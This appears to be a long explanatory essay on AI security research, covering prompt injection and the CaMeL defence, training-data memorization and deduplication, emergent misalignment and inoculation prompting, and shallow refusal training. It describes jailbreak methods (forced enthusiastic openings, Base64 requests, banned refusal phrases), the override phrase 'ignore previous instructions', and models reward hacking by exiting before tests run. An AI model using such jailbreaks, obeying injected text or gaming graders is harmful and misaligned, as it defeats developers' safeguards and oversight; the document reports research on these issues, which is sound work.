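SQL injection ranked second on MITRE's 2025 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, up from third the year before. In March 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued an alert, *Eliminating SQL Injection Vulnerabilities in Software*, after attackers exploited such a flaw in a file-transfer product to compromise thousands of organizations. The agencies urged manufacturers to use parameterized queries from the start and to review their code for places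 where they hadn't.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives a more optimistic account. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, one of the centre's technical directors, says that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare in websites. Both accounts can be true, because MITRE's ranking combines the number of newly reported flaws with their severity and does not estimate the share of websites that have them. Parameterization protects only the queries in which programmers use it, and a single careless line in a widely used product can expose many organizations.

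### Why prompt injection may not have the same fix

The NCSC suggested in 2023 that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). David C argues in a post that the comparison is dangerous because it encourages security staff to expect an equivalent of the parameterized query.

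Prompt injection does resemble SQL injection. Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. If the model follows that text, data has taken effect as an instruction, as it did in the shop. But a database treats commands and values differently by design, so developers only have to keep user text on the correct side of an existing boundary. David C argues that a language model has no such boundary because all it does with any text is predict the next token. Training a model to prioritize certain instructions, or marking some of the text as data, adds a distinction that isn't built into the technology.

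David C therefore prefers to think of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Developers can usually fix an ordinary one, but David C says that with a language model they should assume some risk will remain and limit the damage by restricting what the system can do. For example, while a model is processing an email from a stranger, it should have no more privileges than the stranger. David C also advises against blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", since attackers can reword them endlessly, and warns buyers about any product that promises to stop prompt injection.

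The argument shows that nobody should count on a complete fix inside the model, but it doesn't show that one is impossible. Predicting the next token doesn't prevent a network from treating tagged text differently, and role confusion may come from how developers train models, not from a limit on what they can learn. David C sometimes says that the risk can't be mitigated and sometimes that there is "a good chance" it never will be.

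Even with better training, a model that summarizes an email would still have to let the email's meaning influence what it writes, whereas the shop's database can compare a card type with a stored value without interpreting it. English also has no formal grammar that assigns the email a fixed place in the task, so Su and Wassermann's definition has no direct equivalent for a prompt.

### Enforcing the boundary outside the model

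David C points developers to CaMeL, a system that enforces the separation in ordinary software. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the details are in a file of meeting notes. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to open the notes, find Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address and the name, but can't use any tools. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program.

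The program has the same role as the SQL command with question marks. It is complete before any untrusted text arrives, so an instruction hidden in the notes can't add a step to it. Someone who can edit the notes could still change the values, for example by replacing Bob's address with their own. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks this record against a security policy before each tool call. If the policy doesn't allow the document to go to that address, the interpreter stops or asks the user.

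Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with injection attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while an agent with no defense completed 84%. The security guarantee is based on CaMeL's design rather than on how many attacks failed in testing, so a cleverer injection can't break it as long as the interpreter works correctly and the policies prohibit the right actions. Somebody has to write those policies, and users who get too many requests for approval may start agreeing without reading them.

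The guarantee covers the system's actions but not the accuracy of what it tells the user. A malicious email can still make the second model produce a false summary, and Debenedetti and colleagues explicitly left such attacks out of scope. The design also works poorly for requests like "do whatever this email asks", where the plan has to come from untrusted text.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are a harder case, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues had a trusted model write the whole plan in advance, with branches for the different screens that might appear. This kept injected instructions from adding new actions, but the agents retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the restriction. Attackers could also change what was on the screen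 to steer an agent into the wrong branch of a legitimate plan, so the system needed further protection.

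## Memorized training data and the removal of duplicates

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word. If that text included private emails or medical records, anyone who can query the model might recover them through an attack called training-data extraction. Researchers went from a convincing attack to a diagnosis and a tested fix in little more than a year. The fix is only partial, whereas parameterized queries remove the cause of SQL injection wherever programmers use them.

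### Recovering text from GPT-2

In 2020, many researchers assumed that large language models would leak little of their training data. They associated leaks with overfitting, which means doing much better on training text than on new text, and GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly overfitted. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that a model can do about equally well on both kinds of text on average and still memorize particular passages.

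In "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models", researchers generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and looked for samples that the model rated as far more probable than a simpler reference, such as a smaller model or a file-compression program, would suggest. They selected 1,800 candidates, and OpenAI confirmed 604 as memorized by checking them against the training data. Most were fairly ordinary, such as news headlines and software licenses, but 16 contained contact details of private individuals.

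The paper stresses that some of these strings came from a single document. The nine random strings it lists as examples each occurred between 10 and 311 times within their document, so GPT-2 was trained on each of them repeatedly. OpenAI had removed duplicate documents from the data, but this did not remove repetition within a document. In the paper's small test with web addresses that one page repeated different numbers of times, GPT-2 reproduced every address that occurred at least 33 times, but not the ones that occurred 8 or 17 times.

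This suggested that repetition might have contributed to the leaks, but a handful of addresses from one page was too little evidence to tell how strong the effect was or whether it accounted for most of the leaks. Carlini and colleagues recommended removing duplicates more carefully, among other measures, but did not test whether that would help.

### Training with and without duplicates

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) ran that test in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* and found repeated text in all four of the standard datasets they examined. One dataset, a collection of web pages called C4, contained the same 61-word passage about wedding designs 61,036 times, even though its creators had already removed repeated paragraphs.

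The researchers built two tools for removing duplicates, or deduplication. One finds any string of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once and deletes the extra copies. It does this efficiently by sorting every position in the dataset alphabetically by the text that follows, which puts identical passages next to each other. The other tool finds whole documents that are nearly the same, such as flight advertisements that differ only in the names of the cities. It breaks each document into a set of short word sequences and estimates the overlap between two sets, A and B, measured as |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. It then compares the likely matches in detail.

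Lee and colleagues trained one model on the original C4 and one on each cleaned version, all with 1.5 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 unprompted passages from each model and measured the share of tokens in runs of 50 or more copied exactly from the training data. The share was 1.926% for the original data, 0.189% after the removal of near-duplicate documents, and 0.138% after the removal of exact repeats. Training on the cleaned data also took less computation, and the models trained on it predicted new text at least as well.

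Removing the duplicates changed the supposed cause directly, so the result is much better evidence than the web addresses. The experiment also showed that the fix was incomplete. When the researchers prompted the models with the beginnings of training passages, even the models trained on cleaned data copied more from passages that had duplicates in the original data than from unique ones.

### How copying grows with repetition

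Lee and colleagues had shown that duplicates matter, but not how much difference each copy makes. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often each 100-character sequence occurred in the training data and how often models generated it. On average, models generated a sequence with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one, although it was only ten times as common in the data.

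Suppose the rate at which a model reproduces a passage follows a power law, G(d) = c · dᵃ, where d is the number of copies in the training data and c is a constant. Then G(10)/G(1) = 10ᵃ = 1,000, so a = 3, and doubling the number of copies makes the model reproduce the passage eight times as often. The exponent is only a rough average, since the curve differs between models, but it implies that cutting a passage from ten copies to one should reduce how often the model reproduces it by 99.9%.

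The effect of deduplication on a whole dataset depends on how much of it is repeated. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 passages that appear once and 10 that appear ten times, and a model copies each repeated passage 1,000 times as often as a unique one. The amount of copied output is then proportional to 1,000 × 1 + 10 × 1,000 = 11,000, so the repeated passages make up about 1% of the passages but produce about 91% of the copying. Deduplication leaves one copy of each passage and lowers the total to 1,010, a fall of about 91%. Nearly all the remaining copying comes from passages that never had a duplicate, so deduplication can't reduce it further.

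Kandpal and colleagues checked the prediction by generating a million samples from each of two of Lee and colleagues' models. The model trained on deduplicated data reproduced about 21 times fewer distinct training sequences. The size of the drop fits the explanation, but it doesn't test the exponent because deduplication changed millions of duplicate counts at once.

An attacker also has to recognize which samples are copied from the training data. The three detection scores from the 2020 attack did little better than chance on sequences that appeared only once in the training data, while the best score reached an AUROC of 0.90 on heavily repeated ones. Deduplication weakened two of the scores but hardly affected the best one, which fell from 0.88 to 0.87, so the rare leaks that remain are still fairly easy to spot.

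The paper mainly explains why an existing attack works, and Lee and colleagues developed the deduplication tools it recommends. ICML still published it. Kandpal and colleagues argue that researchers should trace privacy vulnerabilities to their causes instead of only identifying them, and that anyone who evaluates an attack should account for duplicates. They do not explain why copying rises so steeply with duplication. Their explanation is statistical in the sense used earlier, and developers could act on it without knowing how a network stores a passage.

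### Larger models and longer prompts

Generating text without a prompt reveals only part of what a model has memorized. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) prompted models with the beginning of a training passage and checked whether the next 50 tokens matched the original exactly. They used the open GPT-Neo models, which range from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and a sample that deliberately included many repeated passages. The percentage of passages reproduced is therefore useful for comparisons but much higher than it would be for typical training text.

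Extraction rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. A model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the sample. The largest model reproduced 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt. The researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different data, to find out how much of this was good guessing. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

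They also tested Lee and colleagues' models. The table compares the model trained on the original C4 with the one trained after exact repeats were removed.

| Study and measure | Original data | Exact repeats removed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: share of tokens copied, no prompt | 1.926% | 0.138% | 14-fold |
| Kandpal and colleagues: distinct training sequences generated, no prompt | 1,427,212 | 68,090 | 21-fold |
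| Carlini and colleagues: passages with under 35 copies completed from a prompt | 3.6% | 1.2% | 3-fold |

Removing duplicates looks much less effective when the tester already has part of the passage. It did not help at all for passages with more than about 100 copies in the original data, possibly because the tool missed near-duplicates.

How easily a passage can be extracted also depends on its content, not only on the number of copies. In another family of models, passages with 138 to 158 copies were easier to extract than passages with 159 to 196, because many in the first group were mostly blank space.

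### What deduplication leaves behind

Developers adopted deduplication quickly. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), a paper on an open model, reports that by April 2022 all but two of the publicly known larger models either used some form of deduplication or came with too little information to tell. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, calls it standard practice. Models trained on deduplicated data still memorized text. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) could draw on 20,000 memorized sequences for each of two such models in its experiment.

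Models can still memorize text after exact duplicates are removed, partly because near-duplicates remain. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) inserted ten copies of a test passage into training data and measured how well an attacker could tell that the model had seen it. The AUROC was 0.90 with exact copies, 0.87 with four tokens changed in the copies, and 0.68 with about a third of the tokens changed, compared with 0.59 for a single exact copy. A tool that looks for long identical strings would miss many of these variants. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorized sequences and retrained the model, which still completed a significant fraction of them.

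Repeated text tends to differ from other text in ways besides repetition, which weakens all the evidence about naturally occurring duplicates. Software licenses, for example, are formulaic as well as common. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing at random which passages to insert into the training data and how many times, from 0 to 256. More copies led to more memorization, and the model with 8 billion parameters needed fewer copies than the one with 1 billion. The same number of copies had less effect among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion, so the original account needs a correction, because memorization depends on how common a passage is relative to the rest of the data.

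Timing also mattered. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not retained them, although *Apertus* (2025), a report on another family of open models, found hints that earlier passages were remembered better. The Hubble models also revealed personal details from biographies that the researchers had paraphrased instead of copying. A tool that searches for repeated wording could easily miss such paraphrases.

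Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that models rarely memorized text they had seen only once, but limited this finding to the comparatively small models they had studied. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that larger models need fewer exposures to memorize a sequence, and that large ones can do it after a single exposure. Those models were trained to memorize random sequences, so the result shows that memorization after one exposure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

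### Books reproduced by deployed systems

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Meta's Llama models, from Llama 3 onward, had memorized some books about ten times as extensively as the researchers' worst-case estimate. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025, because such systems have safeguards that the open models lacked. It counted only passages of at least 100 words that were reproduced almost exactly.

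Researchers recovered 95.8% of the text of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They needed a jailbreak for Claude and GPT-4.1 but not for Gemini or Grok. The high figures are extreme cases, since most of their attempts recovered 10% or less, even though they mostly chose books that a Llama model was known to have memorized. They used different settings for each system and warn against ranking the systems by these results. Newer models have since replaced all four.

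A model with a low score may still have memorized the book. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) studied fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. After fine-tuning on a writing task, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of some books that were not in the fine-tuning data. This measure is looser than Ahmed and colleagues' because it counts matches as short as five words, and most of the matching text was in runs of fewer than ten. But some runs exceeded 460 words, while GPT-4o had produced none longer than 26 before fine-tuning. In a Llama model, chat training had suppressed the copying almost completely, and fine-tuning brought most of it back.

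Duplication probably explains much of this. Sentences from the middle of famous novels occur tens of times in the training datasets examined in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026). Wei and colleagues found that when they inserted passages from popular and unpopular books equally often, their models memorized both about equally well, which suggests that fame matters mainly because it produces more copies. The main source is more likely to be complete copies of the books than quotations on websites, since Liu and colleagues could not find 90% of the longest copied passages in two very large collections of web text. Outsiders can't confirm the role of duplication in commercial models, because companies keep their training data secret.

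### Why developers could act on the explanation

The explanation was easy to act on because it identified something developers could change, the number of copies in the training data. Before training, they can count the copies with ordinary software and delete the extras without making the model worse. An attacker can later use a longer prompt or fine-tune the model, but can't put the deleted copies back. With role confusion, developers have nothing comparable to count and delete.

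A measurable cause of memorization is not always practical to change. Model size also affects memorization, and developers choose it directly, but a smaller model is less capable, so few would shrink one to protect privacy. Deduplication can have drawbacks too. Lee and colleagues point out that some tasks depend on memorized facts, and that removing repeated strings could delete an author's credit but leave the text it belongs to. They say a password or medical record that appears only once should be kept out of the training data altogether.

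Developers who want to keep a passage in the training data but prevent verbatim copying can change the training method instead. The *Apertus* models were trained with "Goldfish loss", which leaves out some tokens when scoring the model's predictions, so the model is never trained to reproduce a complete passage. They showed no verbatim memorization of test passages, even after 128 exposures.

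## Emergent misalignment and its later remedies

Developers can also change what a model learns from its training data by rewriting the prompts but not the responses. This remedy, inoculation prompting, came at the end of a short chain of research that began with a surprising result in February 2025. The papers' dates and citations show fairly well how much the explanation contributed.

### Insecure code and the teaching control

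In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with replies. Every reply contained insecure code that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Training on one narrow kind of bad behavior had made the model misaligned in general, meaning that it acted against its developers' intentions.

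The researchers tested the model with open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, or 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task.

The original study had two control datasets. One kept the requests and replaced the insecure code with secure code. The other kept the insecure replies and changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a class. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned.

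The teaching control is already a partial explanation in Woodward's sense, because it identifies something that changes the outcome. Both models learned to write the same insecure code, so the code alone can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference is in what a reply implies about its author. A well-meaning assistant might write vulnerable code for a class, but one that gives it to an unsuspecting user looks malicious.

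The control did not explain why malice in coding would spread to medical advice, or what changed inside the model. It also did not fully isolate the effect of motive, because the new requests that changed the apparent motive also gave every insecure reply a distinctive context. The model could have learned to be misaligned only in that context. ICML accepted the paper despite these gaps, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026.

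### Persona features

Four months after the first paper, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an explanation based on the model's internal representations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as training on insecure code. Reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each answer instead of an example to copy, also had this effect. A score contains very little information, so the researchers suspected that the model already had a representation of broadly bad behavior and that training only had to strengthen it.

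They looked for this representation in four steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It gave them 2.1 million features for GPT-4o.
2. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and selected 1,000 features from those whose average activity had risen most.
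3. They "steered" the model with each feature by adding a multiple of the feature's direction d to the hidden state h, so that h′ = h + αd. A positive α raises the feature and a negative α lowers it. They limited α so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.
4. They read the texts that activated the most influential features.

Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on role-play jailbreaks. Raising it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several others represented sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

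Wang and colleagues concluded that a model learns many characters from its original training text, some more likely than others to give bad advice. Training on the harmful examples strengthens those characters because that is an easy way to fit the examples, and the model takes on their other habits as well.

Bayes' rule can roughly illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that it is playing a malicious character and a 99% probability that it is playing a helpful one. The malicious character adds unrequested flaws to code half the time, and the helpful one does so 1% of the time. One unrequested flaw multiplies the odds of malice by 0.5/0.01 = 50, which raises its probability from 1% to 34%, and a second flaw raises it to 96%. If the user asks for the flaw, both characters comply equally often, so the odds stay the same. Fine-tuning doesn't literally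 apply Bayes' rule, but the example shows how training on identical code could affect a model differently depending on whether the user asked for the flaw.

Steering changes the model's internal state directly, so it is a more precise test than rewording a prompt. The steering results support the idea that these features help cause the misbehavior, but the features don't fully explain it. Different harmful datasets produced different patterns of misbehavior, and none matched the pattern any single feature produced. For example, strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more false statements.

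The feature also served as an early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which the misalignment tests still found nothing. Repairing the model was easy. Training on about 120 examples of secure code lowered the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. This repair doesn't require knowing about personas, and it may be less complete than these scores suggest. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful chat, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the prompt imitated a coding task, which is low but about ten times the rate on ordinary prompts.

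### How inoculation prompting works

In October 2025, two groups published the same method for preventing the problem during training. It has four steps:

1. Start with training data that demonstrates something useful together with something unwanted.
2. Add a short instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behavior, and leave the responses unchanged.
3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
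4. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated this with answers to math problems written in capitalized Spanish. They wanted a model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish, so they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." This raised the rate at which a small Qwen model answered in capitalized English from almost zero to 75% under one neutral prompt and 35% under another.

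Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the broad misalignment that emerged from training on three datasets, one of which was insecure code, although the models still learned the narrow behavior in each. "You are evil" worked much less well, and a prompt that closely resembled an effective one but didn't mention errors in the code had no effect.

The other paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tested the method on four kinds of unwanted behavior: writing programs that cheat on tests, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreeing with users' wrong answers, and writing abusive replies on Reddit. The researchers trained one model entirely on programs that passed the visible test but failed on other inputs. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had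 before training.

Tan and colleagues think the method works because the instruction makes the unwanted behavior less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. To test this, they first taught a model that someone named Alice speaks German, then trained it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice." This prevented the model from speaking German in other roles, but the same prompt failed when they skipped the first stage. A similar experiment with capital letters gave a weaker result.

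This account also predicts that prompts work better as inoculations when they bring out the behavior more strongly before training. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the prompts reduced cheating after training even though none of them made the untrained model cheat, so surprise is probably not the whole explanation.

### Reward hacking in Anthropic's training

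The most realistic test came in November 2025, when MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a high score, for example by making a program exit before the tests run so that the grader records a pass. Models that learned such tricks in Anthropic's training environments became misaligned on unrelated tests.

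Ordinary safety training removed emergent misalignment in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. Inoculation, in this case telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, reduced it by 75% to 90%. Inoculation did not work when the researchers rewrote the prompts of finished episodes and fine-tuned a model on those episodes. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has started using inoculation to train its Claude models.

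In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the study with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they report that the models reliably learned to hack but became misaligned only inconsistently. They also tried inoculation, and misalignment on two of their tests was highest with inoculation prompts. This is weak evidence against the method, because they trained a small model only once per prompt, with a setting they later suspected of reducing misalignment. They suggest that open models may associate hacking with immorality less strongly than Claude does, in which case inoculation would have little misalignment to prevent.

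### Did the remedy need the explanation?

The teaching control is directly linked to inoculation. Tan and Warncke worked on both the original study and the first inoculation paper. Tan and colleagues argue that the teaching requests worked as a kind of inoculation, and Wichers and colleagues credit the original study with already showing that the method prevents emergent misalignment. The control was an early working version of the method, although its designers meant it to test what caused the effect.

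The internal explanation seems to have mattered less. Neither inoculation paper cites Wang and colleagues, whose work had been public for about four months. That doesn't rule out influence, and both papers cite *Persona Vectors* (2025), in which Chen and colleagues pushed a model's internal state toward a bad trait during training so that the model would not learn the trait itself. Research on personas may therefore have helped suggest the idea, but writing an inoculation prompt did not require OpenAI's features.

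Trial and error could probably have found the remedy too. Wichers and colleagues were looking for a way to cope with flawed grading and learned only later that Tan's group was testing the same idea. They compared many instructions, which requires no theory, and an automated search could compare more. But instructions unrelated to the unwanted behavior worked poorly, and few people would start by asking a model for the behavior they wanted to prevent. The teaching control gave researchers a reason to try that.

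### Explanations since then

Researchers had identified the persona features by examining models that were already misaligned, so the features might have reflected the misalignment without causing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this problem by extracting the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning and comparing their effects with those of random directions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for the likely source of the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

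Other researchers have asked why training produces broad misalignment when the examples require only a narrow kind. Soligo and colleagues found that the two kinds correspond to different directions inside the model, and that fine-tuning reaches the broad one by default. This is compatible with the persona account. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule and found no convincing run that fitted the training data equally well with less broad misalignment. They could also use a model's internal activity before the harmful training to partly predict how it would answer each question afterward.

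*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers an alternative to the persona-shift explanation, in which harmful training damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct and consistent. To distinguish the two explanations, the paper proposes repeating the harmful training while forcing the model to preserve how each character answers a questionnaire. If the assistant still became villainous, that would suggest its persona can shift without this collapse.

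The persona account also has trouble explaining a result from Tan and colleagues. They created a dataset in which the assistant merely expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it too caused emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceives malice even here, but if a taste for bad music counts as malice, the account could fit any result.

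### Where inoculation fails

Inoculated models can become misaligned again when a prompt resembles the inoculation prompt used in training. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used the same unusual format as those answers. The inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" lowered this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. But when the inoculation prompt was also included at test time, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often led the model to claim to be Hitler. The triggers depended heavily on the inoculation prompt's wording. With a different inoculation prompt, only prompts that closely resembled it triggered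 the behavior.

The teaching control had the same weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching data gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question mentioned preparing class materials. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%. So in at least one model, the teaching requests had partly hidden the effect instead of preventing it.

Inoculation may have done better at Anthropic because its models trained on their own responses, whereas most of Dubiński and colleagues' models trained on text from elsewhere. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own responses, the inoculation prompt triggered misalignment 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it trained on another model's. Anthropic's models also wrote out their reasoning. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on data that included reasoning lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Data from the same source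 with the reasoning removed lowered it to 6.3%, so the reasoning itself accounts for only a small part of the drop.

A model that ties what it learns to the training prompt may tie the wanted behavior to that prompt too. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examines seven setups and finds that this sometimes happens. Varying the wording of the inoculation prompt restored the wanted behavior but also brought back some of the unwanted behavior. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) measures the loss on a sports task. The table gives its results for a Qwen model. The trigger rate measures how readily related cues set off the unwanted behavior, and leakage measures how much of it appears without them.

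| Method | Trigger rate | Leakage (0 to 1) | Wanted behavior retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 54.2% | 0.887 | 89.7% |
| Standard inoculation | 43.9% | 0.285 | 19.3% |
| Stratified inoculation | 32.1% | 0.137 | 96.2% |
| Inoculation with a new token | 0.1% | 0.119 | 98.5% |

Standard inoculation reduced leakage as intended, but it also kept the model from learning most of what the developers wanted to teach it. Wichers and colleagues had found little loss of wanted learning in their four settings, so the size of the loss evidently depends on the task.

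*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) introduced stratified inoculation, which adds the instruction only to examples that show the unwanted behavior and mixes in clean examples with other prompts. Developers therefore have to sort their data. Mistaking bad examples for clean ones increases leakage, while the opposite mistake has comparatively little effect. Every version of the method also requires developers to know in advance which behavior they want to prevent.

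The method in the last row of the table replaces an ordinary instruction with an invented word, which should leave fewer everyday phrases that can act as triggers. But this safeguard is not reliable. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied a similar idea earlier in training, and the models still responded to English words of similar meaning. A prompt that mentioned quarantine raised their misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51.

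## Why refusal training breaks easily

Refusal training teaches models to decline harmful requests, but in a way that is easy to get around. This is nearly the opposite of emergent misalignment, in which training teaches more than developers intended. In 2023 and 2024, three groups of researchers explained this weakness in refusal training. One looked at the goals of training, another at the words of a model's reply, and the third at activity inside the network. Their explanations are mostly compatible, but some were much more useful than others for building a defense.

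### Conflicting goals and gaps in training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes. One is competing objectives, the conflict described earlier between following instructions and refusing. For example, an attacker can ask the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The model follows that instruction because it is harmless in itself, but a refusal would be very unusual after such an opening in ordinary text.

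The other, mismatched generalization, happens because models learn to understand many more kinds of text than their refusal training covers. GPT-4 could read requests in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, but its refusal training probably included no such requests.

To test the first cause, the researchers made small changes to their attacks. GPT-4 complied with 22% of 32 harmful requests (seven) when the attack told it to open enthusiastically, and with 6% (two) when it was told to open with "Hello!" Forbidding the usual refusal phrases worked on 25% of the requests, while reversing those rules worked on none. This suggests that the wording matters, but the sample was tiny, and neither opening worked on Claude v1.3.

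Wei and colleagues could not inspect the models or their training data, so their evidence was indirect. Much of it came from new attacks they designed around the two causes. For each of the 32 requests, at least one attack in their collection worked on GPT-4 and at least one on Claude. This partly supports the theory, although an attack can succeed for reasons its designer didn't have in mind.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" predicted that larger models would not solve the problem. Scaling does not remove the conflict between goals, and refusal training may not cover each new ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand Base64 requests, so GPT-4's greater ability had created a new weakness. The paper concluded that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that can't read an encoding can't flag a harmful request written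 in it. It also considered training against particular attacks insufficient. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, but other attacks still worked.

Other researchers soon took up the two causes. The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) credits them with helping people design attacks and defenses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called them a hypothesis and tried to make them more precise. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for mismatched generalization, from attacks that a model resists individually but not when they are combined.

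The effect on AI companies is harder to trace. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the preliminary results, but that doesn't show either company changed its training because of them. Developers could infer that they needed broader refusal training, and perhaps safety goals from the start of pretraining, but the paper gave them nothing to measure.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compares chat models with their base models, the versions before any refusal training. The chat version of Llama 2 began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. The base version gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Those few words made a model without refusal training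 look almost as safe as one with it, because text that opens with an apology rarely goes on to help.

To check whether refusal training relies on this shortcut, they had a model without safeguards write harmful answers to the same requests. They then measured how much the chat and base versions disagreed about each successive token of those answers. For request x and answer y, the disagreement at position k is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

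D_k = Σ_v P_chat(v | x, y_<k) · log [P_chat(v | x, y_<k) / P_base(v | x, y_<k)]

where y_<k is the answer up to that point and the sum runs over every possible next token v. The divergence is zero when both versions give the same probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chat version gives a 99% probability to "Sorry" as its first word and 1% to "Sure", while the base version gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is then about 1.54. If, some way into a harmful answer, the two versions split 60–40 and 55–45 between two possible words, the divergence is only about 0.005.

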